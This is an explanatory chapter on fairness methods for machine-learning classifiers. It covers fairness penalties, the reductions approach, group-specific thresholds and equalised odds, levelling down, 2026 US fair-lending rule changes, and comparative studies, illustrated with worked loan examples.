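Suppose the loan classifier accepts anyone with a score above 0. In group 0, 62% of applicants score 1 and the rest score −1, so the average is 0.24. In group 1, 40% score 2.1 and the rest score −1, which also averages 0.24. The covariance between group and score is zero, but the acceptance rates still differ by 22 percentage points. The classifier has met the constraint by giving higher scores to the people it already accepted in group 1.

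Subtracting 1.5 from every score leaves the covariance at zero, because both groups' average scores fall by the same amount, but the classifier now accepts nobody from group 0 and still accepts 40% of group 1. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that such linear substitutes do not depend on the intercept, the constant that a model adds to every score.

They also show that the problem gets worse with flexible models, which can change a few people's scores drastically with little loss of accuracy. In a test with 1,000 training examples from the Adult dataset, tightening the covariance limit on a flexible classifier had no effect on the real gap when regularisation was light, but reduced it when regularisation was stronger.

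Mutual information calculated from probabilities has a similar weakness. If everyone in group 0 has a predicted probability of 0.55, while 55% of group 1 have a probability of 1 and the rest have 0, the estimated mutual information is zero because both groups average 0.55. But a 50% threshold accepts all of group 0 and only 55% of group 1.

Better substitutes limit the influence of extreme scores. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) passes positive scores through a hyperbolic tangent, a curve that levels off at 1, and counts negative scores as 0. On a small artificial dataset, this substitute tracked the real gap more closely than the covariance did.

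Lohaus and colleagues instead keep a convex substitute and choose λ by measuring the real gap. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the gap changes continuously with λ. If the classifier favours group 0 at one value of λ and group 1 at another, the gap is therefore zero at some value between them, which their method finds by repeatedly halving the interval. The method reached gaps close to zero on all six datasets tested. On Adult, however, every method that achieved demographic parity did so by making the same prediction for almost everyone.

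### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, put the constraint on the decisions themselves. They turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary weighted training runs. For demographic parity, the method works like this:

1. The developer requires each group's acceptance rate to be within ε of the overall rate. Every such limit gets a multiplier, which is the price of breaking it.
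2. Two players compete over one quantity, the error rate plus the total price of the violations. The first player picks a classifier to make it small. The second picks the multipliers, which may add up to at most B, to make it large.
3. In each round, the second player raises the multipliers on the limits that earlier classifiers broke.
4. The first player replies by training a new classifier with a separate cost for accepting and for rejecting each person.
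5. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by switching. The final classifier picks one of the classifiers from all the rounds at random each time it makes a decision.

With two groups, the multipliers increase the loss for accepting people from one group and decrease it for accepting people from the other. These adjustments cancel out when weighted by group size. In the loan pool, an increase of 0.2 for group 0 goes with a decrease of 0.3 for group 1.

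| | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, repays | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Group 0, defaults | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Group 1, repays | 1 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Group 1, defaults | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. These weights are similar to those from reweighing (0.89, 1.27, 1.24 and 0.76), but reweighing calculates its weights once, from the data, while the reductions method keeps changing its weights in response to the classifiers' decisions. If the discount rises above 1, accepting a defaulter from group 1 has a lower cost than rejecting them, so training treats that person as a repayer, much as massaging does.

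Choosing at random between models can achieve trade-offs that no single value of λ produces. Using model 1 for a random half of the decisions and model 2 for the rest gives 25% error and a 15-point gap, provided both models' gaps favour the same group. That meets the 15-point limit with fewer errors than model 3, but two identical applicants can get different decisions. A lender that finds this unacceptable can train classifiers over a grid of surcharges and keep one of them, at the risk of more errors or a slightly larger gap. This grid search is practical with two groups, but with four the grid already has three dimensions.

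Agarwal and colleagues prove two bounds for the final classifier. Its error rate exceeds that of the best randomised classifier that satisfies the limits by at most 2ν plus a term that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. It exceeds the limit for a group by at most (1 + 2ν)/B plus terms that depend mainly on the group's size and are about ten times as large for a group with a hundredth as many people.

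The bounds are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting results. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the theory allows for up to 26 million rounds and still leaves 10 points of slack. It also assumes that the first player always finds the best classifier for the current costs, which real training algorithms only approximate. The method acts mostly through weights, so it probably loses much of its effect on networks large enough to fit every training example, as reweighing does.

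The limit is easy to misread because it applies to the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation software, warns that the gap between two groups can be twice the number the user enters. A setting of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points.

### Decisions without the group attribute

The methods of Zafar and of Agarwal need each person's group during training but not when the model makes a decision. This is a practical advantage for a lender that can't ask applicants about their race, or whose applicants decline to answer. Post-processing with group-specific thresholds usually needs the group at both times.

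It is less clear that these methods avoid treating groups differently. US law distinguishes disparate impact (unequal results) from disparate treatment (decisions based on the protected characteristic). Zafar and colleagues say their models avoid disparate treatment because the group attribute is not among the inputs. But an accurate model trained with the costs in the table will still use whatever information about the group its inputs contain.

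Consider applicants with the same features, and let π be the share of them who belong to group 1. On average, the surcharge for accepting one of them is 0.2 × (1 − π) − 0.3 × π. Accepting is then the cheaper choice if their probability of repaying is above

0.6 − 0.25π

A model given each applicant's group would use a cut-off of 60% for group 0 and 35% for group 1. Without the group, it uses 40% when four in five applicants with the same features are in group 1, and 57.5% when one in ten are. Someone from group 1 whose features are unusual for that group therefore loses most of the benefit of the lower cut-off, while someone from group 0 with features typical of group 1 receives it.

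Lohaus and Kleindessner (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found signs of this in neural networks. The more strongly they pushed a network towards demographic parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from its internal state. They could also closely reproduce a fair network's decisions by training a network to predict both the outcome and the protected attribute, then merging the two outputs. They argue that such methods amount to disparate treatment and are likely unlawful in many situations under US law.

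Shkabrii and colleagues' measurements only partly support the claim that parity makes the group easier to recover. They trained simple linear models to predict sex from the embeddings of networks trained on Adult, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 71.7% for an ordinary network, 80.0% after adversarial training, 71.0% with the prejudice remover and 60.5% with FairSplit. More flexible models predicted sex with 78% to 81% accuracy for every method, so none of the penalties removed the information. But a network can contain this information without using it in its decisions. The cut-off formula is stronger evidence because it shows that an accurate model would use the information.

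In-processing can avoid disparate treatment if the term means using group membership as an input, but often does not if it means deliberately applying different standards to people because of what their features suggest about their group.

### How much penalties achieve

Shkabrii and colleagues compared several penalties on Adult and CelebA, with men and women as the groups. The CelebA task was to predict whether a celebrity's photograph was labeled "attractive". For each method, they kept the settings that preserved at least 95% of an ordinary model's average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks people), then chose the one with the smallest acceptance gap. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

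| Method | Adult, acceptance | Adult, true positive rate | CelebA, acceptance | CelebA, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.4 | 9.3 | 52.8 | 36.8 |
| Adversary | 6.1 | 21.8 | 45.9 | 26.0 |
| Prejudice remover | 3.6 | 24.7 | 25.1 | 3.1 |
| HSIC on predictions | 1.9 | 27.8 | 23.9 | 3.3 |
| FairSplit | 1.0 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 2.6 |

On CelebA, closing the acceptance gap also closed the gap in true positive rates. The ordinary model's acceptance gap was larger than the 40-point difference in base rates, so its predictions exaggerated a real difference. On Adult, the ordinary model's acceptance gap was about equal to the 19.8-point difference in base rates, and three of the four penalties reduced the acceptance gap but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates.

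FairSplit seems to avoid this conflict on Adult, but probably because the model accepts very few people of either sex. Its false positive rates were almost identical for men and women. Given the base rates, the two gaps in the table are then possible only if the true positive rates are just 10 to 20 points above the false positive rate. Shkabrii and colleagues also note that the scores on Adult cluster below 0.5. Average precision does not reveal the low acceptance rate, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The result resembles the nearly constant classifiers that Lohaus and colleagues found on the same dataset.

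FairSplit has a proven upper limit on the gap between groups' average scores. This gap can differ from the gap in decisions, as in the loan example. The calculated limit was twice the actual gap in average scores on Adult and 14 times the gap on COMPAS.

A fairness penalty reduces predictive performance much more when the groups' base rates are far apart. Shkabrii and colleagues trained models to predict who is smiling in CelebA, resampling the data to vary only the difference in base rates. With a 5-point difference, FairSplit cut the acceptance gap from 4.0 to 0.7 points and lowered average precision by 0.9 points. With a 45-point difference, it cut the gap from 45.7 to 20.3 points and lowered average precision by 6.7 points.

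Strong mutual-information penalties also reduce accuracy. Monnier and colleagues tested theirs on subgroups of the Adult dataset defined by sex and race, adding up how far each subgroup's acceptance rate was from the overall rate. The penalty reduced this total from 1.10 to 0.19 and accuracy from 84.6% to 78.8%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate. A rival penalty reduced the total to 0.08, but accuracy was only 60.2%.

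### Groups with few examples

A penalty requires an estimate of the disparity from the training data, and most neural networks are trained on small batches of that data. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a batch of 128 contains about six of its members on average. If only a quarter of those have the favourable outcome, about one batch in five will contain no members of the group who can be used to measure equal opportunity, and the rest will give very noisy estimates.

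Monnier and colleagues saw the effect of this when they divided Adult into eight groups by sex, race and relationship status. They needed a penalty strength of about 0.16 to bring the acceptance rates of every pair of groups within 20 points of each other. Doing the same for true positive rates required a strength of about 12.6, roughly 80 times as much, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. The results were weakest for the non-white groups, which had few high earners for the model to learn from.

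Shkabrii and colleagues retrained their models on a version of CelebA in which one gender made up only 5% of the training data. An ordinary model had an acceptance gap of 54.0 points. FairSplit still reduced the gap to 18.2 points and the HSIC penalty on predictions reduced it to 19.4, but adversarial training had almost no effect, with a gap of 52.3. One likely reason is that an adversary can be right 95% of the time by always guessing the larger group. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs, so even 5% may be thousands of people, and the experiment therefore tests the effect of a small share of the data more than the effect of a small number of examples.

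COMPAS is a harder test. Shkabrii and colleagues divided its 5,278 defendants into four groups by gender and age, the smallest with about 260 people. FairSplit cut the largest gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions from 35.2 to 16.8 percentage points. The largest gap in true positive rates fell from 24.9 to 23.8 points, well within the variation between training runs.

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, point out that small groups make fairness constraints unstable, and propose a gentler objective. In its simplest form, with two groups, it is

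π₀L₀ + π₁L₁ + κ × π₀π₁ × |L₀ − L₁|

where π₀ and π₁ are the group shares, L₀ and L₁ are the groups' average losses, and κ is between 0 and 1. In the loan pool, if κ = 1 and group 1 has the higher loss, this works out as 0.36L₀ + 0.64L₁. The penalty shifts weight to the group with the larger loss, but the weight on the other group stays positive. Raising group 0's loss can therefore never improve the objective, so the objective gives no reward for levelling down. An ordinary penalty of λ × |L₀ − L₁| does reward it in this pool once λ exceeds 0.6. In exchange, the gentler objective does not guarantee that the gap will fall below any particular limit.

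## Adjusting decisions after training: group-specific thresholds and equalised odds

A fairness penalty requires control over training, which a lender lacks if it buys its model from a vendor. Post-processing methods work from the model's output instead. Hardt and colleagues published the best-known one together with their definitions of equal opportunity and equalised odds. It uses the model's decision or score and the person's group to change some of the decisions.

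The resulting rule is called a derived predictor. It may be partly random, but the only information it uses about an applicant is the model's output and the applicant's group. To set the rule, the lender needs past cases with a known output, group and outcome. Summary counts of these cases are enough, so whoever sets the rule does not need to see individual records.

### The error rates a lender can reach

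Suppose the model gives only a yes or a no. For each group, a derived predictor then consists of two numbers. The lender accepts a share α of the people the model accepts and a share β of the people it refuses, choosing them at random. The group's new rates are

new TPR = α × TPR + β × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = α × FPR + β × (1 − FPR)

Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four extreme rules. For the loan classifier from the first section, they produce these pairs of false and true positive rates:

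| Rule | α | β | Group 0 (FPR, TPR) | Group 1 (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Keep the model's decisions | 1 | 0 | 20%, 80% | 20%, 60% |
| Reverse every decision | 0 | 1 | 80%, 20% | 80%, 40% |
| Accept everyone | 1 | 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, each group's four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Varying α and β between 0 and 1 gives every point inside it and none outside. The more accurate the model is for a group, the larger the parallelogram. Here group 1's parallelogram lies entirely within group 0's.

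Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point has to lie in both parallelograms. Finding the best one is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly, with four variables (α₀, β₀, α₁ and β₁). The lender minimises the expected cost of its errors subject to

0.8α₀ + 0.2β₀ = 0.6α₁ + 0.4β₁

0.2α₀ + 0.8β₀ = 0.2α₁ + 0.8β₁

The first line requires equal true positive rates, and the second requires equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the first.

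### What happens to the applicants

If both kinds of error cost the same, the solutions are as follows.

| | Model alone | Equalised odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 repayers accepted (of 420) | 336 | 252 | 336 |
| Group 0 defaulters accepted (of 180) | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Group 1 repayers accepted (of 200) | 120 | 120 | 160 |
| Group 1 defaulters accepted (of 200) | 40 | 40 | 120 |
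| Acceptance rate, group 0 and group 1 | 62%, 40% | 48%, 40% | 62%, 70% |
| Total error | 24% | 32.4% | 28% |

Equalised odds changes no decision in group 1. In group 0, the lender randomly reverses about 27% of the acceptances and 7% of the refusals. About 99 people lose a loan, 90 of whom would have repaid it. About 15 people gain one, and 10 of them will default. The extra acceptances are needed because the random refusals also cut group 0's false positive rate to about 15%, and equalised odds requires it to match group 1's 20%.

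Equal opportunity does not change the decisions for group 0. In group 1, the lender now lends to a random half of the 240 people whom the model refused. Of these 120 new borrowers, 40 repay and 80 default, which raises the group's false positive rate from 20% to 60%. The 40 who repay clearly benefit. The 80 who default get money they wanted, but also a debt they cannot repay and a worse credit record.

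The equal opportunity result depends on the assumed costs. If lending to a defaulter costs more than about 1.4 times as much as refusing a repayer, the cheapest solution is to leave group 1's decisions unchanged and cancel a quarter of group 0's acceptances at random. Lenders usually lose far more on a default than they earn on a good loan, so equal opportunity could also mean turning away 84 creditworthy people in group 0 without helping anyone in group 1.

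### Using scores instead of decisions

If the model also produces a score, the lender can lower the threshold for group 1 instead of using coin tosses. Only a third of the people whom the model refused in group 1 would repay, but those just below the threshold are probably more likely to repay than that. The lender can therefore reach the same true positive rate with fewer defaults.

As the threshold moves from high to low, a group's false and true positive rates trace its ROC curve. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender picks a point on each group's curve with the same true positive rate. This requires one threshold per group and no randomness.

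Equalised odds is harder because the groups must also have the same false positive rate, and their curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender refuses or accepts everyone. The lender can, however, reach any point below a group's curve by mixing two thresholds. It refuses everyone below the lower threshold, accepts everyone above the upper one, and accepts people in between with a fixed probability. The best results achievable for both groups therefore lie on whichever curve is lower, so the lender has to treat every group as if its score were no more informative than the worst-predicted group's. Hardt and colleagues also prove that the method is nearly optimal if the original score is, a result the next section examines.

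### The credit-score case

Hardt and colleagues applied their method to 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. Default meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

A score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates, corresponded to a default rate of 18%. The hypothetical lender breaks even at that rate, so accepting a defaulter costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would not default. They compared five policies:

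| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under a single threshold for everyone. Demographic parity reversed this disparity. Equal opportunity removed it at less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity.

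Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because it prevented the lender from using the scores' greater accuracy for white people. The lender also lent more cautiously under equalised odds, so people of every race who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan.

The profit figures are illustrative because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account as a default on the new loan. At a score of 620, the chance of defaulting on a particular new loan was only about 2%. They chose the broader definition because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly.

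### Levelling down

In the loan example, equalised odds reduces the number of repayers in group 0 who get loans by 84 and does not benefit group 1. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to this kind of levelling down, in which one group's loss does not help the other.

They give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can reclassify as high risk the Black patients whose low-risk predictions are least certain. This catches more cancers but leads to more unnecessary scans, and at some point the extra scans are no longer worthwhile. If a gap remains at that point, the hospital can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. Some of their cancers then go undetected, and no Black patient is better off.

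Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down follows from how developers choose models. A parity criterion limits the difference between groups' rates but not the rates themselves, so a model satisfies demographic parity whether it accepts everybody or nobody. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain people with uncertain predictions. The most accurate model that achieves parity therefore often lowers one group's rate while raising the other's.

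To see how common this is, they ran example code from two popular toolkits. On the Adult dataset, they used the Fairlearn toolkit's reductions method to equalise acceptance rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. Reweighting the training data had the same effect on a German credit dataset, so the problem is not specific to post-processing. Readers cannot see this effect if a report gives only the difference between groups.

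These tests are weaker evidence than the cancer example, because the worse-off group did gain. Whether the other group's loss was needless depends on whether the benefit is scarce. A hospital that can afford only 1,000 scans must scan fewer people in one group to scan more in another, and Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition of levelling down excludes losses that make someone else's gain possible.

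Their alternative is a minimum rate for every group. If the lender has to accept at least 80% of repayers in each group, the cheapest solution is the one in the equal opportunity column of the table above, even when defaults are expensive. But the 80 extra defaults still occur, and someone has to decide how high the minimum should be.

Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds by arguing that it makes inaccurate predictions expensive for the lender. A lender that only maximises profit may decide that better data on a small group isn't worth the cost. Under equalised odds, poor predictions for group 1 also lose the lender good customers in group 0. If the lender improved the model until group 1's rates matched group 0's, it could stop reversing decisions and win back those 84 repayers.

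This gives the lender a reason to act only if it can improve the model, and until it does, the 84 people share the burden. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

### Decisions by lottery

With random reversals, two people in the same group with the same score can receive different decisions, and neither could have done anything to change the result. It is hard to give a refused applicant a reason for a decision that a random number determined. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that identical runs of the threshold method in Fairlearn, which is widely used, produced different results because the software chose between thresholds at random. Fixing the random seed made the results repeatable, but they were still just as arbitrary for the people concerned.

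The lender can reduce the randomness in several ways. Equal opportunity requires no randomness if the lender's score is sufficiently fine-grained. For equalised odds, a score lets the lender randomise only for applicants between the two thresholds and give everyone else a definite answer. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, first find the best attainable error rates for each group, then choose the mixture of thresholds that reaches them with the fewest expected changes to the original decisions.

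They also allow small gaps to remain. In the loan example, a lender that accepts a 10-point gap in true positive rates could halve the number of reversals in group 0. With small gaps allowed, their method approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalised odds and equal predictive values at the same time on COMPAS and census income data. The three can't all hold exactly for a useful but imperfect model when base rates differ.

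### Using the group at decision time

With group-specific thresholds, people with the same score can receive different decisions because of their group. In US lending, this is probably unlawful when the groups are defined by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination on these grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly bans different cut-off scores by race or sex in hiring tests.

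Until 2026, lenders also had a legal reason to reduce disparities. Under Regulation B, which implements ECOA, a neutral policy could be unlawful if it had a disproportionate effect on a protected group without sufficient justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this disparate-impact test in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the statute has no language about effects, unlike other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims. The old test relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, one of which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

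The same rule narrowed the main legal route to openly group-specific lending. Profit-making lenders could previously offer special purpose credit programmes to people who shared a characteristic such as race if, under the lender's usual standards, those people would probably not get such credit or would get it on worse terms. According to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, creditors can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as the shared characteristic.

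Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Volkova (2026) describes in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* how seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose credit programmes.

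The law here is still unsettled. The CFPB's rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to challenge the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such lawsuit.

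Supreme Court decisions that allow disparate-impact claims in employment and housing still stand, and states can also act on their own. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California legislators have passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing.

In late 2026, US lenders face less federal pressure to measure and reduce disparities, but thresholds that differ by race remain legally risky. Hardt and colleagues argue that ignoring race does not make a model neutral, because other features can reveal it. This is a good argument about fairness, but it does not change what ECOA prohibits.

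### One threshold method, eight evaluations

Two studies from September 2026 tested post-processing on a wide range of data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied Fairlearn's threshold method in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, agricultural loans, healthcare, school performance and a benchmark collection. Two of the evaluations used the same law-school data. Each evaluation included two or three types of model, for a total of 21 combinations of evaluation and model type.

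The study measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions. The demographic parity constraint reduced this gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points. Counting the law-school data only once changes the first result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which evaluation is kept. With an equalised odds constraint instead, the method narrowed the corresponding gap in 15 of the 21 combinations.

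Two checks explain why the method failed to reduce five of the large gaps. Some groups were tiny, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data, and a single extreme group determines this measure. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the method reduced the gap in 13 of 14 cases. The remaining failure was a random forest that had memorised its training data. Thresholds chosen on that same data worked badly for new people, but choosing them on held-out data nearly eliminated the gap.

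| Data and model | Gap before and after (points) | Same comparison with the check |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 (small groups removed) |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 (small groups removed) |
| School performance, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 (held-out thresholds) |
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 → 3.0 | – |
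| Agricultural loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 → 3.1 | – |

There is only weak evidence that the method harms models that are already nearly fair. The three increases were 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and two of them came from the agricultural loans, where the groups were types of business.

A more worrying result came from Lending Club, a consumer lender, where the groups were income quartiles. Before the adjustment, a gradient boosting model predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers overall, but 2.8 times as often in the poorest quartile as in the richest. After the adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, although the actual default rate was 20%. Parity may not be the main cause of the high rate of predicted defaults, because the method chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight however rare defaults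 are. The study did not test that objective without the parity constraint.

### Six methods at an Ontario college

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a public college in Ontario that buys software to predict which new students will finish their programme on time. Advisers contact students the software flags as at risk. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica on the college's data and treated it as a black box. They kept 42,138 of their 168,550 student records for testing.

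A positive prediction here means the student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. McConvey and colleagues tested six methods of adjusting predictions, separately for age, gender and residency. The replica predicted success for a larger share of international students than of domestic students, and the methods changed that gap as follows.

| Method | Domestic, predicted to succeed | International, predicted to succeed | Gap (points) | Predictions changed |
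|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16.0 | – |
| One retuned threshold for everyone | 79.4% | 91.6% | 12.2 | 942 |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 75.6% | 91.6% | 16.0 | 0 |
| Relabelling uncertain cases | 71.3% | 92.1% | 20.8 | 1,141 |
| Flipping predictions by a bias score | 75.6% | 91.2% | 15.6 | 76 |
| Correcting with a substitute model | 75.6% | 95.6% | 20.0 | 706 |
| Group thresholds aimed at a 50% rate | 47.0% | 43.6% | 3.4 | 15,485 |

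Only the group-specific thresholds came close to parity, and they did so by flagging more than half of all students, when the college can support only about 8% to 25%. Among international students who succeeded, the share correctly predicted to succeed fell from 98% to 50%. This result reflects the target more than the use of group thresholds, because the researchers chose the 50% target. A target of 82% would have kept the number of flagged students about the same.

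Two methods widened the gap because the researchers' versions treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group but already had the higher rate of positive predictions. When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lower rate, relabelling uncertain cases cut the gap to 8.6 points, while the substitute-model method changed nothing.

For gender, flipping predictions according to a bias score nearly equalised the true positive rates for women (99.8%) and men (99.5%) by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues call such results "fairness theatre", because the reported measure improves while more students who need help go unnoticed.

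The study covers one college and a replica whose predictions may differ from the vendor's, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. It also shows that a higher rate of positive predictions is not always an advantage. Relabelling in favour of domestic students narrowed the gap, but the system then missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%.

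## Is it enough to adjust the thresholds of the most accurate model?

Group-specific thresholds are quick to set and leave the trained model alone. If they also gave the best possible accuracy for any given gap, a lender would have little reason to reweight its data or add a fairness penalty. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. The most accurate predictor that satisfies equalised odds needs only two facts about each applicant: the true probability that they will repay, given everything on record, and their group.
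2. The scores of a well-trained model are close to those probabilities.
3. Decisions based on nearly correct probabilities are nearly as good as decisions based on correct ones.

A lender that wants equalised odds should therefore train the most accurate model it can and adjust the thresholds afterwards.

### Why accurate probabilities would be enough

Hardt and colleagues use a substitution to prove that the probability and the group are sufficient. Suppose a lender has a rule that satisfies equalised odds and uses all of an applicant's features. An applicant from group 1 has a 70% probability of repaying. The lender randomly picks another member of group 1 with the same probability and gives the applicant that person's decision under the rule. Among people in the same group with the same probability, the features hold no further information about who will repay, so the substitution leaves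 each group's true and false positive rates unchanged. The new rule makes as many errors as the old one but uses only the probability and the group. The proof also works for equal opportunity and demographic parity.

They then show how much a lender loses by using a model's scores in place of the true probabilities. If no wrong decision costs more than 1, some rule derived from the scores and the group satisfies equalised odds with

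expected cost ≤ lowest possible cost under equalised odds + 2√2 × d

Here d measures how far the scores are from the true probabilities. It is the largest difference, over all groups, outcomes and thresholds, between the share of people whose score is above the threshold and the share whose true probability is above it. If d is at most two percentage points, the lender's error rate is at most 5.7 points higher than that of the best possible rule.

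The condition is fairly weak because it concerns shares of people, not individual scores. A model can also do well with a large d, because thresholds depend only on how the scores rank people within each group. Scores that are too extreme do no harm if the ranking is right.

But nobody can calculate d for a real model, because the true probabilities are unknown. We need experiments to find out whether trained models are accurate enough.

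### Unprocessing 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets. Five were the American Community Survey tasks, which they ran once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. The sixth, a US survey of medical care with 49,075 records, brought the total to 11 evaluation settings.

In each setting, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms, choosing the training options at random. Four were ordinary algorithms, such as gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The other 16 each combined an ordinary algorithm with one of five fairness methods. Two of these methods change the training data, and the other three, which include both versions of the reductions method, change the training process.

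Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers compared methods built on different underlying models, so a fairness method could score higher only because its model was better. They also typically made post-processing close the gap between groups completely but let other methods close only part of it, which reduces accuracy less.

Suppose a network trained with a fairness penalty is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap, and an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a 20-point gap. Neither is better on both counts. Cruz and Hardt make such models comparable as follows:

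1. They take the penalised network's scores and choose the thresholds for each group that give the highest accuracy, ignoring the gap. They call this unprocessing, because it roughly reverses post-processing. The network might now be 81% accurate with an 18-point gap.
2. They compare this accuracy with the ordinary model's 82%. Neither model is now under a fairness constraint, so the comparison shows which has the better scores.
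3. They set new thresholds on the better model that limit its gap to 5 points.
4. They compare the result with the original penalised network, which has the same gap.

The study unprocessed all 1,000 models in each setting and selected the most accurate one on validation data. It then adjusted that model's thresholds for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with the original 1,000 models on separate test data. The gap was the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two groups.

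In all 11 settings, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within the 95% margins of error. Finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available. The reductions method took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

Some of the settings were easy because, with two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 10 points in four of the five census tasks, and below one point in two of them. The tasks with four groups were harder. On the four-group income task, for example, the most accurate model started with a gap of 38 points.

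Fairness methods may still be useful during training. In three of the five tasks with four groups, the model with the most accurate scores had been trained with a fairness method. This may be partly luck, since 250 of the 300 gradient boosting models in each setting used one. The practical lesson is still to adjust the best available scores, however the developer obtained them.

All six datasets were tabular, a type of data on which gradient boosting works very well. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they measured fairness only by equalised odds.

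### When the model discards what a fair decision needs

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which adjusting an accurate model fails badly. In a lending version of the example, half of applicants repay. Group 1 contains 90% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters. The only other feature is whether the applicant has savings. In both groups, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have them.

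| | Applicants per 1,000 | Share who repay | Fewest errors | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, savings | 370 | 97% | Accept | Accept |
| Group 1, no savings | 130 | 69% | Accept | Refuse |
| Group 0, savings | 130 | 31% | Refuse | Accept |
| Group 0, no savings | 370 | 3% | Refuse | Refuse |

A classifier that minimises errors accepts all of group 1 and refuses all of group 0, with an error rate of 10%. Its decisions contain no information about savings. Post-processing that starts from these decisions can satisfy equalised odds only by accepting the same share of both groups at random. Its error rate is then 50%. Accepting everyone with savings would satisfy equalised odds with an error rate of 20%.

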